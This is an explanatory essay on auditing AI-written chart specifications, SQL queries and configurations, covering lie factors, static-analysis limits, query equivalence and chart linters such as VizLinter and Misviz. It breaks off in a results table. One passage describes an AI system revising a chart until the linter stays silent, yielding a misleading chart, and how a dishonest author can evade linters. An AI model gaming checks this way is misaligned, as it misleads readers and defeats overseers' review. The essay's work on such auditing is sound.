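# Auditing AI-Generated Charts, Queries and Configurations Through Their Specifications

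## What a specification is and how it becomes a chart, a table or a running system

When asked for a chart, an AI system usually writes a short text, such as plotting code or a chart description, which a plotting library turns into an image. Similarly, it writes a query to get figures from a database, or a configuration file to set up a cloud service. The user then relies on what other software produces from that text. Someone checking the work can read the text, examine the finished product, or do both, and the choice matters because some faults are visible in only one of them.

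The *specification* is the formal text from which software produces the result. The *artifact* is the finished product that a person sees or relies on: a chart image, a table of query results, a deployed cloud system. Between them stands the *renderer*, the software that does the producing, which may be a plotting library, a database engine or a deployment tool. The *environment* is whatever else affects the outcome, such as default settings, software versions, and outside files or services. With D for the data, the relation is

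A = R(S, D, E)

or in words, the renderer R produces the artifact A from the specification S, the data D and the environment E.

The chain also includes a link before the formula and one after it. The first is *intent*, meaning what the person who asked for the artifact wanted it to show or do. The last is the reader, who draws a conclusion from A. The renderer has no access to intent. It works from S, which is the AI system's guess at what the person meant. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* calls the problem under-specification, meaning that a request in ordinary language leaves so much open that the language model has to fill in the rest. For example, "Chart home sales for 2015 and 2016" doesn't specify the type of chart, the source of the figures or the starting value of the axis. The AI system either specifies these in S or leaves them to the renderer's defaults.

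Since R is a function, the same S, D and E always give the same A, provided that E includes things like the clock and any random numbers. If two people run the same specification and get different charts, then the data, the environment or the version of the renderer must differ. But many combinations of specification and data can produce the same picture, so an auditor who has only the picture cannot work out which of them produced it.

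### Declarative specifications and general programs

A Python script that draws a chart is a specification in this sense, but it is also a general program made up of steps. It can loop, branch, fetch files from the internet and compute the height of a bar with any arithmetic. A reader has to work out what the steps produce together. A *declarative* specification states what the result should be and leaves the steps to other software. *Introduction to Vega-Lite*, a University of Washington course notebook, explains that with this approach, a person making a chart links columns of data to features such as horizontal position or colour, and writes no loops or low-level drawing commands.

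Vega-Lite is a language for describing charts. Its specifications use JSON, a plain-text format made up of named fields and their values. Satyanarayan, Moritz and colleagues (2017), in *Vega-Lite*, define a single chart as a tuple of four parts:

(data, transforms, mark-type, encodings)

The data is a table of rows and named columns. Transforms filter the rows or compute new columns. The mark type is the shape that represents the data, such as a bar, line or point. Each encoding ties a column to a visual channel and has seven parts: the channel, the field (the column's name), the data type, an optional constant value, functions such as averaging, a scale and a guide. A scale is the function that converts data values into positions, sizes or colours. A guide is the axis or legend that readers use to convert these back into data values.

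An author can leave out most of these parts. Satyanarayan and colleagues describe how the software then fills the gaps by rule, giving a numerical column on the vertical axis a linear scale and a column of unordered categories a palette of varied hues. This keeps specifications short but makes them harder to audit, because part of what determines the picture is in the renderer rather than the text. The line between specifications and general programs is also blurred. A Vega-Lite transform can contain a small formula, such as a condition that keeps only the rows for Seattle.

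### A worked example: two years of home sales

Suppose that a region recorded 15,509 home sales in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016, and that an AI system answers a request for a chart with this Vega-Lite specification:

```json
{
  "data": {"values": [
    {"year": "2015", "sales": 15509},
    {"year": "2016", "sales": 16303}
  ]},
  "mark": {"type": "bar", "clip": true},
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "year", "type": "nominal"},
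    "y": {"field": "sales", "type": "quantitative",
          "scale": {"domain": [15000, 16500]}}
  }
}
```

The `domain` entry makes the vertical axis run from 15,000 to 16,500, and `clip` keeps the bars inside that range. The renderer creates a bar for each of the two rows, then builds a linear scale that maps 15,000 to the bottom of the plot and 16,500 to the top. On a plot 300 pixels high, every five sales above 15,000 add one pixel, so the 2015 bar is about 102 pixels tall and the 2016 bar about 261. The second bar is 1,303/509 = 2.56 times as tall as the first, although sales rose by 794, or 5.1%.

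According to Vega-Lite's documentation page *Scale*, an axis for ordinary numerical data includes zero unless the author supplies a custom range. If the AI system had left out the `scale` entry, the 2016 bar would therefore have been 1.051 times as tall as the other, in line with the data.

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes on the design of charts, proposed a measure for this kind of distortion. The *lie factor* is the size of the effect shown in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data, with both sizes expressed as percentage changes. A chart that draws the change in proportion scores 1. datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* reproduces one of Tufte's cases, a New York Times graphic about fuel-economy standards. The required mileage rose from 18 to 27.5, or 53%, while the graphic showed an increase of 783%, which gives a lie factor of 14.8. For the home sales:

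- effect shown: (1,303 − 509) / 509 = 156%
- effect in the data: (16,303 − 15,509) / 15,509 = 5.12%
- lie factor: 156 / 5.12 = about 30

There is a shortcut for bar charts. If the bars start at a baseline b, and the two values are v₁ and v₂, the lie factor is

[(v₂ − v₁) / (v₁ − b)] ÷ [(v₂ − v₁) / v₁] = v₁ / (v₁ − b)

The second value cancels out, so the distortion depends only on how close the baseline is to the first value. Here the distortion is 15,509/509. An auditor can therefore calculate it from S and D without looking at the chart.

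Lebedev (2001), in *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, objected that Tufte's method of dividing one percentage change by another inflates the lie factor, and proposed dividing the growth ratios instead. That lowers the fuel-economy graphic's lie factor from 14.8 to 5.78, and would lower the home-sales chart's from 30 to 2.56/1.051, or 2.4. Jim Heimer, a commenter on the same page, replied that Tufte invented the measure and had defined an effect as a percentage change. The dispute is about definitions, and either version is usable if applied consistently. Both describe the geometry of the drawing, so a lie factor of 30 is not evidence that readers will overestimate the growth thirtyfold.

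A *misleader* is a feature of a chart that leads readers to a wrong conclusion about the data, such as the truncated axis in the home-sales chart. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) notes that recent taxonomies document more than 70 types. It also reports earlier results for human readers on two sets of test charts. Average accuracy was 80% on ordinary charts and 39% on misleading ones in CALVI, and 89% and 49% in CHARTOM. CHARTOM gives the cleaner comparison because it pairs each question with an ordinary and a misleading chart of the same data.

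Whether a zero or non-zero baseline misleads depends on the chart. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) includes a real chart about Brexit whose axis begins at 36%, which exaggerates the gap between the two sides, and a real plot of global average temperature whose axis is so wide that the warming looks almost flat. Developers and users of Vega-Lite have argued over whether the software should include zero when the chart's author doesn't specify. In *Should we revise the rule for including zero in positional scale domains?*, a public Vega-Lite discussion thread, one participant defended the zero default, arguing that a badly chosen zero is obvious at a glance. A misleading non-zero start is subtler, so authors are less likely to notice and correct it.

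The environment can also change the axis. In a later revision of the software, yhoonkim (2022) added a configuration setting that turns off the zero default for most charts, except ordinary bar and area charts. If the AI system had drawn the home sales as a line and given no range, the same data and encodings would produce an axis starting at zero under one configuration and just below 15,509 under another. Dates can also vary with the environment because Vega-Lite's time scales use the computer's local time zone. A sale registered near midnight can therefore appear under different dates for readers in different countries.

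### Queries and configurations

Database queries fit the same formula. The following one uses SQL, the standard query language, to count closed sales by year:

```sql
SELECT year, COUNT(*) AS sales FROM transactions
WHERE status = 'closed' GROUP BY year;
```

Nothing in it fixes how to search the table or in what order. The database engine decides that. A storage configuration is declarative too. In a simplified notation (cloud providers have their own, longer formats), it might read:

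```yaml
bucket: home-sales-records
public_read: true
```

A bucket is a named container for files in cloud storage. A deployment tool creates a bucket from these two lines, and anyone on the internet can read its contents.

| | Chart | Query | Storage configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (S) | Vega-Lite text | SQL text | Configuration file |
| Data (D) | Two rows of sales figures | The `transactions` table | The files in the bucket |
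| Renderer (R) | Vega-Lite's software | Database engine | Deployment tool |
| Environment (E) | Time zone, chart settings, version | Engine version and settings | Provider's defaults, account-wide rules |
| Artifact (A) | Image | Table of counts | Bucket in service |

A saved chart image does not change, but a storage bucket stays in service while its environment changes. An administrator who later forbids public access across the account changes the bucket without changing its specification.

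The three kinds of artifact can also be inputs to one another. *DashQL* (2023) describes a language that extends SQL with a statement for drawing charts. Every chart in it gets its data from a query, and the system can complete the Vega-Lite specification from the columns and statistics of the query's result. If the `WHERE` line above drops sales that a clerk filed under "completed", the chart can be wrong even though its specification is correct.

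Software engineers also use "specification" to mean a description of what the customer wants. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly promotes "specification-driven development", in which the team verifies the finished system against such a description. A clearer word for this is *requirement*. For example, "The heights of the bars must be proportional to the sales" is a requirement. A person or a program can test a chart against that sentence, but no plotting library can draw a chart from it. The Vega-Lite text generates the chart but contains no standard for judging whether the chart is right. Auditing an artifact through its specification means checking the text that generates it against the requirements.

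### Where in the chain a fault shows

The auditor asks which faults are visible in S, which in A, which only in D or in the intent, and which nowhere in the chain. The fault in the home-sales chart as written is visible in both S and A, because the number 15,000 appears in the specification and at the bottom of the axis in the image, where a reader may not notice it.

If the AI system adds `"axis": null` to the vertical encoding, the renderer omits the axis and its labels. The image then looks the same as a chart of 509 and 1,303 sales drawn from zero. A reader can't tell the two apart from the image alone, but the specification still contains the 15,000.

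Other faults are easier to find in the artifact. In an example from Vega-Lite's documentation, a line chart's horizontal axis is restricted to the range from 300 to 450, but that setting alone does not stop the line from continuing outside the frame. Someone who reads the specification without knowing this rule will expect the line to stay inside, while the problem is immediately visible in the image. Sometimes S contains only part of the answer. If an author replaces the explicit range in the home-sales chart with `"zero": false`, the renderer works out the start of the axis from the data and rounds it. A reader can tell from the text that the axis need not include zero, but not where it begins. If it began at 15,500, the lie factor would be 15,509/9, or roughly 1,700.

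*Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) groups misleaders partly by what the chart's author manipulated, such as the data or the scale. Cherry picking, which means showing only a selected part of the data, belongs to the data group. An auditor can see the selection in the specification if a filter there made it. But if the file was trimmed before the specification used it, the auditor can find the selection only by comparing the file with the fuller data.

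The University of Washington's notebook contains a mild case of this. It charts average precipitation for Seattle, New York and Chicago, and shows Seattle as the lowest. The specification correctly calls for an average and the bars correctly show it, but the table holds data for only April, August and December. According to the notebook, Seattle does have the lowest average of the three, so the conclusion is correct, but neither the chart nor its encodings could have established that.

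Whether the storage bucket's configuration is correct depends on the intent. `public_read: true` is right for statistics that an agency wants to publish and a serious fault for a file of clients' names and addresses. The two lines and the bucket's behaviour are the same in both cases.

Some errors can't be found by checking any step from the database to the finished chart. Suppose sales fell to 15,303 in 2016, but a clerk typed 16,303 into the register. The database holds the wrong number, the query counts or copies it correctly, the specification is sound, the chart matches the data, and the person who asked for the chart gets what they wanted. Only a second record of the sales, kept by someone else, would reveal the mistake.

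## What static analysis can and cannot establish about a specification

*Static analysis* means checking a program or specification by examining its text, without running it. Compilers have used it since the early 1960s, and programmers also use it to find bugs. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, contrast it with testing. A test shows what a program does on one input, while static analysis can cover every possible input, including data that nobody has collected yet. This matters for a dashboard that redraws a chart every month, because someone who checks September's image learns little about October's.

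A static analysis tool first parses the specification's text into a tree of its parts. A *linter*, the simplest kind of tool, then compares the tree with a list of rules and reports violations. To check that a bar chart's axis includes zero, a linter for Vega-Lite reads the mark type and the two numbers in the `domain` entry under the vertical encoding. For the home-sales chart these numbers are 15,000 and 16,500, so the linter reports a violation.

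A Python script can cut the axis in the same place without containing either number:

```python
low = min(sales) // 1000 * 1000
high = -(-max(sales) // 500) * 500
ax.bar(years, sales)
ax.set_ylim(low, high)
```

The `//` operator divides and rounds down, so the first line rounds the smallest figure down to a multiple of 1,000. The second line rounds the largest figure up to a multiple of 500. With sales of 15,509 and 16,303, the axis runs from 15,000 to 16,500. With sales of 509 and 1,303, it runs from 0 to 1,500, and nothing is wrong with the chart.

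A linter that looks for a non-zero number inside `set_ylim` finds nothing here. A more thorough analyser follows the values through the program, but it has to approximate them because it doesn't have the sales figures. The teaching notes *Static Analysis* illustrate this with a variable that equals 42, which an analyser might describe as at least 40, at least 0, or simply an integer. All three descriptions are true, but each is less precise than the one before. For the script above, an analyser can work out that `low` is a multiple of 1,000 and, if sales are never negative, at least 0. That description fits both a zero baseline and a cut one, so the analyser should answer "maybe" when asked whether the baseline is cut.

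### Soundness, completeness and Rice's theorem

An analyser is *sound* if it misses no fault of the kind it targets, and *complete* if it never raises a false alarm. Either property is easy to get alone, since a tool can be sound by flagging every chart or complete by flagging none. On a sample of charts, the corresponding measurements are *recall*, the share of real faults the analyser flags, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct. But usage varies. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others.

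Ideally, a tool would be sound and complete and would always finish. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that rules this out for general programs. In modern terms, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program in a Turing-complete language whether the program has that property. A *Turing-complete* language, such as Python or JavaScript, can express any computation a computer can carry out.

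Møller and Schwartzbach give a short proof for the question of whether a variable always keeps the same value. It adapts easily to the start of an axis:

```python
low = 0
run(other_program)
low = 15000
```

Here `low` changes from zero only if `other_program` finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether `low` ever changes could therefore tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can do that, so no such analyser can exist.

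Møller and Schwartzbach prove that the limit remains even if the analyser only has to handle programs that always finish, so an auditor cannot avoid it by ignoring scripts that never finish and therefore never draw a chart. Suppose a script counts the rows in its data file, runs `other_program` for that many steps, and cuts the axis only if `other_program` finishes in time. The script always finishes. But whether any data file would lead to a cut axis depends on whether `other_program` would finish if left to run, and Turing showed that no general method can answer that question. Rice likewise noted that his result still holds for primitive recursive functions, a restricted class whose computations always end.

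An analyser for a general language must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to answer, and tool designers choose which of these to accept. Møller and Schwartzbach describe analysers that answer "maybe" when unsure, which engineers try to make give a definite answer as often as possible. They also say that analysers for real languages often sacrifice some soundness for precision and speed. Even short programs can be hard to analyse. For example, a script with no loops can check whether three given whole numbers have cubes that add up to 42. Whether any such numbers exist was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when a search found an answer after more than a million hours of computing.

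The theorem still allows a lot of checking. It concerns what programs do, so questions about their text, such as whether `set_ylim` appears, are easy to answer in any language. An auditor who has the script, the data file and the environment can also run the script once and read the axis. But they can't, in general, establish what the script will do with next month's file.

### Which queries a program can compare

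Restricting a language can make definite answers possible again, but only if the restriction is tight enough, as database queries show. To check whether an AI system's query does the same job as a trusted one, an auditor needs to know whether the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they return the same answer on every possible database. One query is *contained* in another if, on every database, each row of its answer also appears in the other's answer. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other.

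A *conjunctive query* selects rows from one or more tables, joins them where values match and keeps certain columns, with all of its conditions linked by "and". Suppose that a table of transactions has the columns buyer, property and status, with no missing values, and consider these queries:

```sql
-- Query A
SELECT t.buyer FROM transactions t
WHERE t.status = 'closed';

-- Query B
SELECT t.buyer FROM transactions t
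JOIN transactions u ON t.buyer = u.buyer
WHERE t.status = 'closed';
```

Query A lists buyers with a closed sale. Query B lists buyers with a closed sale who also appear somewhere in the table, which all of them do. Ignoring repeated rows, the two are equivalent, and a program can prove it. *Static Analysis and Optimization*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Databases*, presents the Homomorphism Theorem, which replaces a question about infinitely many databases with a finite search. Write each query as the pattern of rows that it needs in order to output a buyer b:

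- A: (b, p, closed)
- B: (b, p, closed) and (b, r, s)

According to the theorem, A is contained in B exactly when some replacement of B's variables with A's variables and constants keeps the output the same and turns each of B's patterns into one of A's. Replacing r with p and s with "closed" does this. A's pattern already appears in B, so B is also contained in A. The search is small because b must stay fixed and B's other three variables have three possible replacements each, which makes 27 combinations.

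The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the query. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But according to the chapter, the difficulty depends on the length of the query, not the amount of data, and queries are usually short.

Full relational algebra, the mathematical core of query languages, also allows negation, as in "buyers with no cancelled sale". With negation, no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of queries. The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle in which a player gets two lists of words, such as (011, 011, 0) and (0, 11, 01100), and must find a sequence of positions that spells the same string from both lists. In this example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2 gives 0110110011 from either list. No algorithm can tell for every pair of lists whether a solution exists. The chapter shows how to turn any such puzzle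 into a query that returns a row only if the database contains an encoded solution. If the puzzle has no solution, the query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing, so a general test of equivalence would also determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Every query in relational algebra finishes on every database, so, as with the chart script, endless running is not the cause.

However, if two queries differ, a program can always find a database that shows the difference by running both queries on every database in order of size. If the queries are equivalent, the search never ends, so practical tools set a limit. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, checks only databases up to a chosen size.

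Ignoring repeated rows was a significant simplification, because SQL keeps them. If a buyer has one closed sale and two cancelled ones, query A lists the buyer once and query B three times, so a count built on query B would be wrong. *Time to Move on* (Aref, Libkin and Martens, 2026) gives a similar example in which a customer places one $1,000 order containing two electronic items. A query that joins orders to items and adds up the order amounts returns $2,000. Removing duplicates from the final result doesn't help, because the sum is already wrong by then.

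Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide containment of conjunctive queries when duplicate rows also count. *Attacking Diophantus* (2026) describes the problem as more than thirty years old, and *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) still listed it as open in October 2026. Aref and colleagues add that the problem becomes undecidable if queries can also combine results with "or", or require two values to differ. Equivalence is easier to decide than containment. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* reports that it is decidable even for some queries with both "or" and negated conditions, under one definition of negation. A tool that compares SQL queries therefore needs to state which parts of SQL it covers and how it treats duplicates.

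### The rule of least power

If weaker languages are easier to analyse, it makes sense to use the weakest one that can do the job. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted this as a design principle. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) places computer languages on a scale from plain descriptions, such as web pages and the contents of databases, through access-control lists, to general languages such as Java and C. Its example is weather data. Other people's software can average or plot the data if a site publishes it in a simple declarative form. But if the site publishes a Java program that displays the weather, a search engine has to run the program to identify the page's subject.

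Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn were mainly concerned with the reuse of information, but an auditor has the same problem as the search engine. They also argue that security problems are easier to identify in simpler languages. For AI-generated charts, following the rule means asking for Vega-Lite instead of Python whenever Vega-Lite can draw the chart. An organisation could go further and forbid parts of Vega-Lite, such as formulas in transforms. The designers of Cedar, a language for access policies, left out loops for a similar reason.

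The rule has drawbacks. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn warn that a language that is too limited leads to clumsy workarounds, which are themselves hard to understand. Following the rule can also hide work from the auditor. If an AI system calculates averages in Python and pastes the results into a Vega-Lite specification, the specification is easy to check but doesn't contain the calculation.

### Chart rules in two libraries

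In *Visualization Linter*, a 2019 student project at the University of British Columbia, Zheng and Sherif compared a weaker and a stronger way of describing charts. They tried to build automatic checks for two JavaScript charting libraries, D3 and Chart.js. D3 gives the programmer low-level control, so a bar chart is a set of rectangles whose positions and heights the program calculates. In Chart.js, the programmer names one of six basic chart types in a field, and there are also fields for the title, data and axis settings.

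The students began with D3. To find slanted labels, their program read each label's rotation from the elements of the finished drawing, but this broke easily if the chart's author had changed the names attached to those elements. They considered having chart authors declare the chart type by hand, which would have been a nuisance, and rewriting D3, which would have taken too long. They switched to Chart.js instead. One of their Chart.js rules is that a line chart's data should take up about two-thirds of the vertical axis. To check this, the program compares the top of the axis, which it reads from one field, with the largest data value in another.

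Sherif and Zheng's slides, also titled *Visualization Linter*, rate how hard 36 rules would be to check in each library:

| Difficulty | D3 | Chart.js |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 14 |
| Medium | 15 | 5 |
| Hard | 15 | 12 |
| Impossible | 4 | 4 |
| Already built into the library | 0 | 1 |

Most of the gain comes from ten rules that went from medium to easy, including the ban on cutting the vertical axis. Only three of the fifteen hard rules became easier. Explicit fields therefore helped most with rules about simple, visible settings, such as the number of colours or pie slices.

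Two students estimated these ratings, and they admit that they mostly implemented rules that were easy and eye-catching. Their Chart.js checks also inspected the chart object at runtime, since data may come from a server and never appear in the source code. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of explicit fields than for the value of static analysis. The chart object doesn't record the space between bars, however, because Chart.js sets it internally, so the students' tool couldn't check it.

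### How far a misleading chart resembles a software bug

Møller and Schwartzbach say that the most successful error-finding tools target operations that are wrong in almost any program, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. Some faults are wrong in almost any chart, such as an encoding that refers to a column that doesn't exist or pie slices that add up to 120%. A bar chart with an explicit non-zero baseline comes close. A checker can find each of these faults by looking at one or two places in the specification or its data, without knowing what the chart is for.

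Many chart rules, however, have legitimate exceptions and are open to disagreement, unlike the rule that a program should not read past the end of a list. The students' list forbids cutting the vertical axis in line charts as well as bar charts, which would rule out a sensible plot of global temperature. It also calls error bars harmful and pie charts bad, which many competent designers would dispute. Zheng and Sherif accept that a rule need not apply under certain conditions, and the slides propose grouping rules by "schools" of data visualisation.

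Whether a chart misleads depends on its reader, whereas dividing by zero has the same result whoever runs the program. A cut axis may mislead one reader but not another who looks at the labels. The four rules that the students rated impossible in both libraries include the "squint test", which involves checking whether a viewer who can't read the text still gets something from the page, and a rule against making users do "visual math". No field in a specification records either, so a linter has to check a stand-in, such as a non-zero baseline or a lie factor above some limit. The linter can be sound with respect to the stand-in and still miss charts that mislead.

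Linters also rely on authors wanting to correct their charts. The students set out to educate chart makers, so each warning links to an explanation, and users of the source-code checker can switch rules off. An author who wants to deceive can ignore the warnings or rewrite the chart until they stop. For example, they could subtract 15,000 from both home-sales figures, plot the remainders from a zero baseline and hide the axis labels. The chart would then satisfy the zero-baseline rule, but the bars would look the same as before. An AI system that keeps revising a chart until the linter reports nothing could produce a similarly misleading chart without any intention to deceive. Missed faults therefore matter more here than in ordinary software, where programmers don't usually choose their bugs to avoid detection.

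A narrow checker is still useful against a dishonest author. If they can't cut the axis explicitly, they have to mislead in some other way, which can leave evidence. Altered sales figures won't match the register, and a baseline computed by several lines of code looks odd where a plain number would do. An overseer can make evasion harder by accepting only specifications in a restricted language and rejecting any that the checker can't analyse. Some honest charts will be rejected too, and their authors will have to rewrite them in a simpler form.

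## Rule-based linters for charts

McNutt and Kindlmann introduced the idea of a chart linter in 2018, with a prototype for matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *VizLinter*, describe a chart linter as a tool that takes a chart or its code, decides whether it passes, and explains any failure. McNutt and Kindlmann's prototype looked for charts that are hard to read and implemented only a few of the many rules they had listed. Draco, also from 2018, ranks possible charts to recommend a good one. VizLinter adapted Draco's rules to find and repair faults in Vega-Lite specifications, and Bavisitter checks charts that a language model has written.

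### Design rules as logical constraints

Moritz, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Formalizing Visualization Design Knowledge as Constraints*, describe a chart to Draco as a list of logical facts, such as its mark type and the column on each axis. Design advice becomes constraints on those facts. Draco rejects any chart that breaks a hard constraint, for example by using the shape of points to show a numerical quantity. Soft constraints express preferences, and each has a weight. The cost of a chart v is

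Cost(v) = w₁n₁(v) + w₂n₂(v) + … + wₖnₖ(v)

where nᵢ(v) is the number of times v breaks soft constraint i, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. The first version had 70 hard and 110 soft constraints, which the team took from CompassQL, an earlier recommendation system.

One soft constraint in the team's slides adds a penalty of 5 when an axis leaves out zero. A chart with such an axis can still rank first if every alternative has a higher total penalty. That makes sense for a tool that suggests designs, but an auditor wants to know about the axis however good the rest of the chart is. Moritz and colleagues also proposed using Draco as a "spell checker" for finished charts.

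The team also learned the weights from experimental data, using 1,100 pairs of charts from two studies of how well people read different designs. The learned weights picked the better chart in 96% of test pairs, compared with 65% for weights set by hand. This is good evidence that Draco can predict which chart suits a reader's task, but the test didn't measure whether it can spot misleading charts.

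### One rule, step by step

Draco and VizLinter both use *answer set programming*. The programmer writes facts and rules, and a general-purpose tool called a solver works out what follows from them. The rule `a :- b, not c.` means that a holds if b holds and the solver cannot derive c. An *answer set* is a collection of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains only conclusions that can be derived. A set of facts and rules can have one answer set, several or none.

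A rule against cut baselines in vertical bar charts could look like this:

```
violation(bar_without_zero, E) :-
    mark(bar), channel(E, y),
    type(E, quantitative), not zero(E).
```

The variable E stands for any encoding. The rule reports an encoding if the chart uses bars, the encoding controls the vertical axis, its column is numerical, and nothing establishes that the axis includes zero.

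The solver can't read Vega-Lite, so a translator first turns the specification into facts. For the home-sales chart, whose axis runs from 15,000 to 16,500, the relevant ones are:

```
mark(bar).
channel(e1, x).  field(e1, year).   type(e1, nominal).
channel(e2, y).  field(e2, sales).  type(e2, quantitative).
```

The check then runs as follows:

1. The solver replaces E with each encoding, which gives one copy of the rule for e1 and one for e2.
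2. The copy for e1 needs `channel(e1, y)`. That isn't among the facts, because the years are on the horizontal axis, so this copy produces nothing.
3. In the copy for e2, the first three conditions all match facts.
4. No fact says `zero(e2)` and no rule can produce it, so `not zero(e2)` holds.
5. The solver adds `violation(bar_without_zero, e2)` to the answer set, and the linter highlights the vertical encoding in the specification.

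The result depends on the translator leaving out `zero(e2)` because the range from 15,000 to 16,500 excludes zero. A translator that checks only for the setting `"zero": false` would not find it and would write `zero(e2)`, following Vega-Lite's default. The linter would then pass the chart even though its rule is correct. A similar rule for line charts would need a translator that also reads the configuration, since the setting that yhoonkim added can turn off the zero default for lines.

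Draco's hard constraints have nothing to the left of the `:-` sign, which means that the listed conditions must never hold together. If the rule above took that form, the home-sales facts would have no answer set, and the solver would report only that the chart is not allowed. That is enough to discard bad candidates but not to explain a fault. Chen and colleagues therefore put the rule's name and the affected channel on the left, so that VizLinter can report what is wrong and where.

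### How VizLinter ranks repairs

VizLinter has 41 rules. Chen and colleagues refined them from Draco's, drawing on interviews with two experts. The rules cover faults within one encoding, conflicts between encodings, mismatches between encodings and marks, and typing errors. Many of these faults stop a chart from rendering or make it show the data incorrectly. The team left out dual axes, legends and poor colour choices.

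Two experts also drew up between one and five possible repairs for each rule, such as changing the mark or forcing the axis to include zero. To rank them, let R be the set of rules that the chart breaks before repair a, and R′ the set that it breaks afterwards. VizLinter calculates:

- share of old faults fixed: g(a) = |R − R′| / |R|
- share of remaining faults that are new: h(a) = |R′ − R| / |R′|
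- score(a) = 0.8 × [g(a) − 0.05 × h(a)] − 0.2 × cost(a)

The cost is an estimate of how much the repair changes the chart. The team adapted this estimate from GraphScape, a model of similarity between charts.

Suppose a chart breaks two rules. One repair fixes both but breaks a third, so g = 1, h = 1 and the term in brackets is 0.95. Another repair fixes one fault and adds none, so the term is 0.5. If both repairs have the same cost, the first scores 0.36 higher. New faults can lower a score by at most 0.04, so the formula gives much more weight to fixing old faults than to avoiding new ones. When a chart breaks several rules, VizLinter chooses one repair for each to maximise the total score. If two rules share a repair, VizLinter must choose it for both or for neither.

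If the home-sales chart breaks only the baseline rule, every repair that satisfies the rule and adds no fault has g = 1 and h = 0, so VizLinter chooses among them by cost alone. Extending the axis to zero would correct the picture. Redrawing the bars as a line would also satisfy a rule about bars, but the axis would still start at 15,000. If the experts had allowed both repairs and the line had a lower cost, VizLinter would recommend the line.

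Chen and colleagues tested VizLinter with 20 people with experience making charts. Each tried to correct 15 faulty charts by hand, then saw the tool's suggestions. On average they fixed 77% of the faults themselves and accepted 90% of the suggestions. They introduced a new fault in 23 of the 300 manual revisions. Only four participants corrected a chart that used more than 20 colours for its categories. Some rejected repairs for ignoring what the chart's author wanted. In one case VizLinter proposed plotting a different column, but participants preferred to keep the original column and stop grouping its values.

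The researchers made all 15 charts break VizLinter's rules. The study therefore shows that the linter's warnings and repairs are useful when a known rule applies, but it does not measure how many misleading charts the linter would miss or how often it would flag a good one.

### Charts written by a language model

Earlier linters focused on rendering failures, but the faults in AI-generated charts are often design problems. In *Bavisitter*, Choi, Lee and Jo asked GPT-4 to produce ten charts for each of 59 datasets and examined a random sample of 200. Two of the researchers found design problems in 104 of these charts and sorted the problems into 23 types. Only seven of the 200 had rendering failures.

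The most common problem, with 31 cases, was using a colour scheme for unordered categories on data that had an order. Marks covered one another in 13 cases, and groups of values had awkward boundaries in ten. Only three charts had a position scale that left out zero, and five had a title that didn't match the specification. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the prompts asked for random charts of sample datasets, so the survey provides little evidence of what a current model does when someone asks it to make a weak result look impressive.

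Bavisitter uses hand-written checks to find these problems in the specification and the rendered image. When it finds one, it suggests a correction in ordinary language, such as "Change mark to bar". If the user agrees, it adds the correction to the prompt and the language model revises the chart. Choi and colleagues chose fixed checks for detection because they are easy to interpret, and because a language model might not list every problem. They demonstrated the system on two examples but did not measure its accuracy. They also found that some problems, such as a wrong title, are hard to detect with simple rules.

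### Misviz: linters and models on the same charts

*Is this chart lying to me?* directly compares linters with models that read images. Its main dataset, Misviz, contains 2,604 real charts, about 69% of them misleading. The misleading charts come from an earlier research collection, a website for bad charts, and a Reddit forum for ugly ones. The others come from a forum for good charts. The labels cover 12 types of misleader, and a chart can have up to three. The annotators hired to label the charts from the ugly-chart forum had PhDs, but they agreed only moderately on the type of misleader (0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

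The second dataset, Misviz-synth, contains 57,665 charts that the team generated with matplotlib from real data tables. Each has either one misleader or none. Because a program drew these charts, the team could also save the code, the data and the *axis metadata*, a table that gives the order, axis, label and relative position of every tick mark. For the home-sales chart, the vertical part could be:

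| Order | Axis | Label | Relative position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 2 | y1 | 15,500 | 1 |
| 3 | y1 | 16,000 | 2 |
| 4 | y1 | 16,500 | 3 |

The team's linter applies six rules to this table. It reports a truncated axis if a vertical axis starts above zero, and an inverted axis if the order is reversed. Two vertical axes with different labels count as a dual axis. The other three rules detect uneven tick steps, bins of unequal size and dates out of order. The home-sales chart would fail only the first rule.

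Real charts come only as images, so software has to recover the metadata. The team retrained DePlot, a model that converts charts into tables, to do this on the synthetic charts. They also trained a classifier that uses the image together with the recovered metadata, and tested nine general-purpose multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The best of the nine were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Both are from 2025, so their scores don't apply to current models.

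The results below are percentages. F1 combines precision and recall and is averaged over misleading and ordinary charts. *Exact match* is the share of misleading charts for which the checker named exactly the right misleaders.

| Checker | Charts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter, true metadata | Synthetic | 99.7 | 52.2 | 69.4 | 51.4 |
| Linter, recovered metadata | Synthetic | 98.7 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 47.6 |
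| Trained classifier | Synthetic | 72.1 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Synthetic | 72.7 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| o3 | Synthetic | 78.4 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 44.3 |
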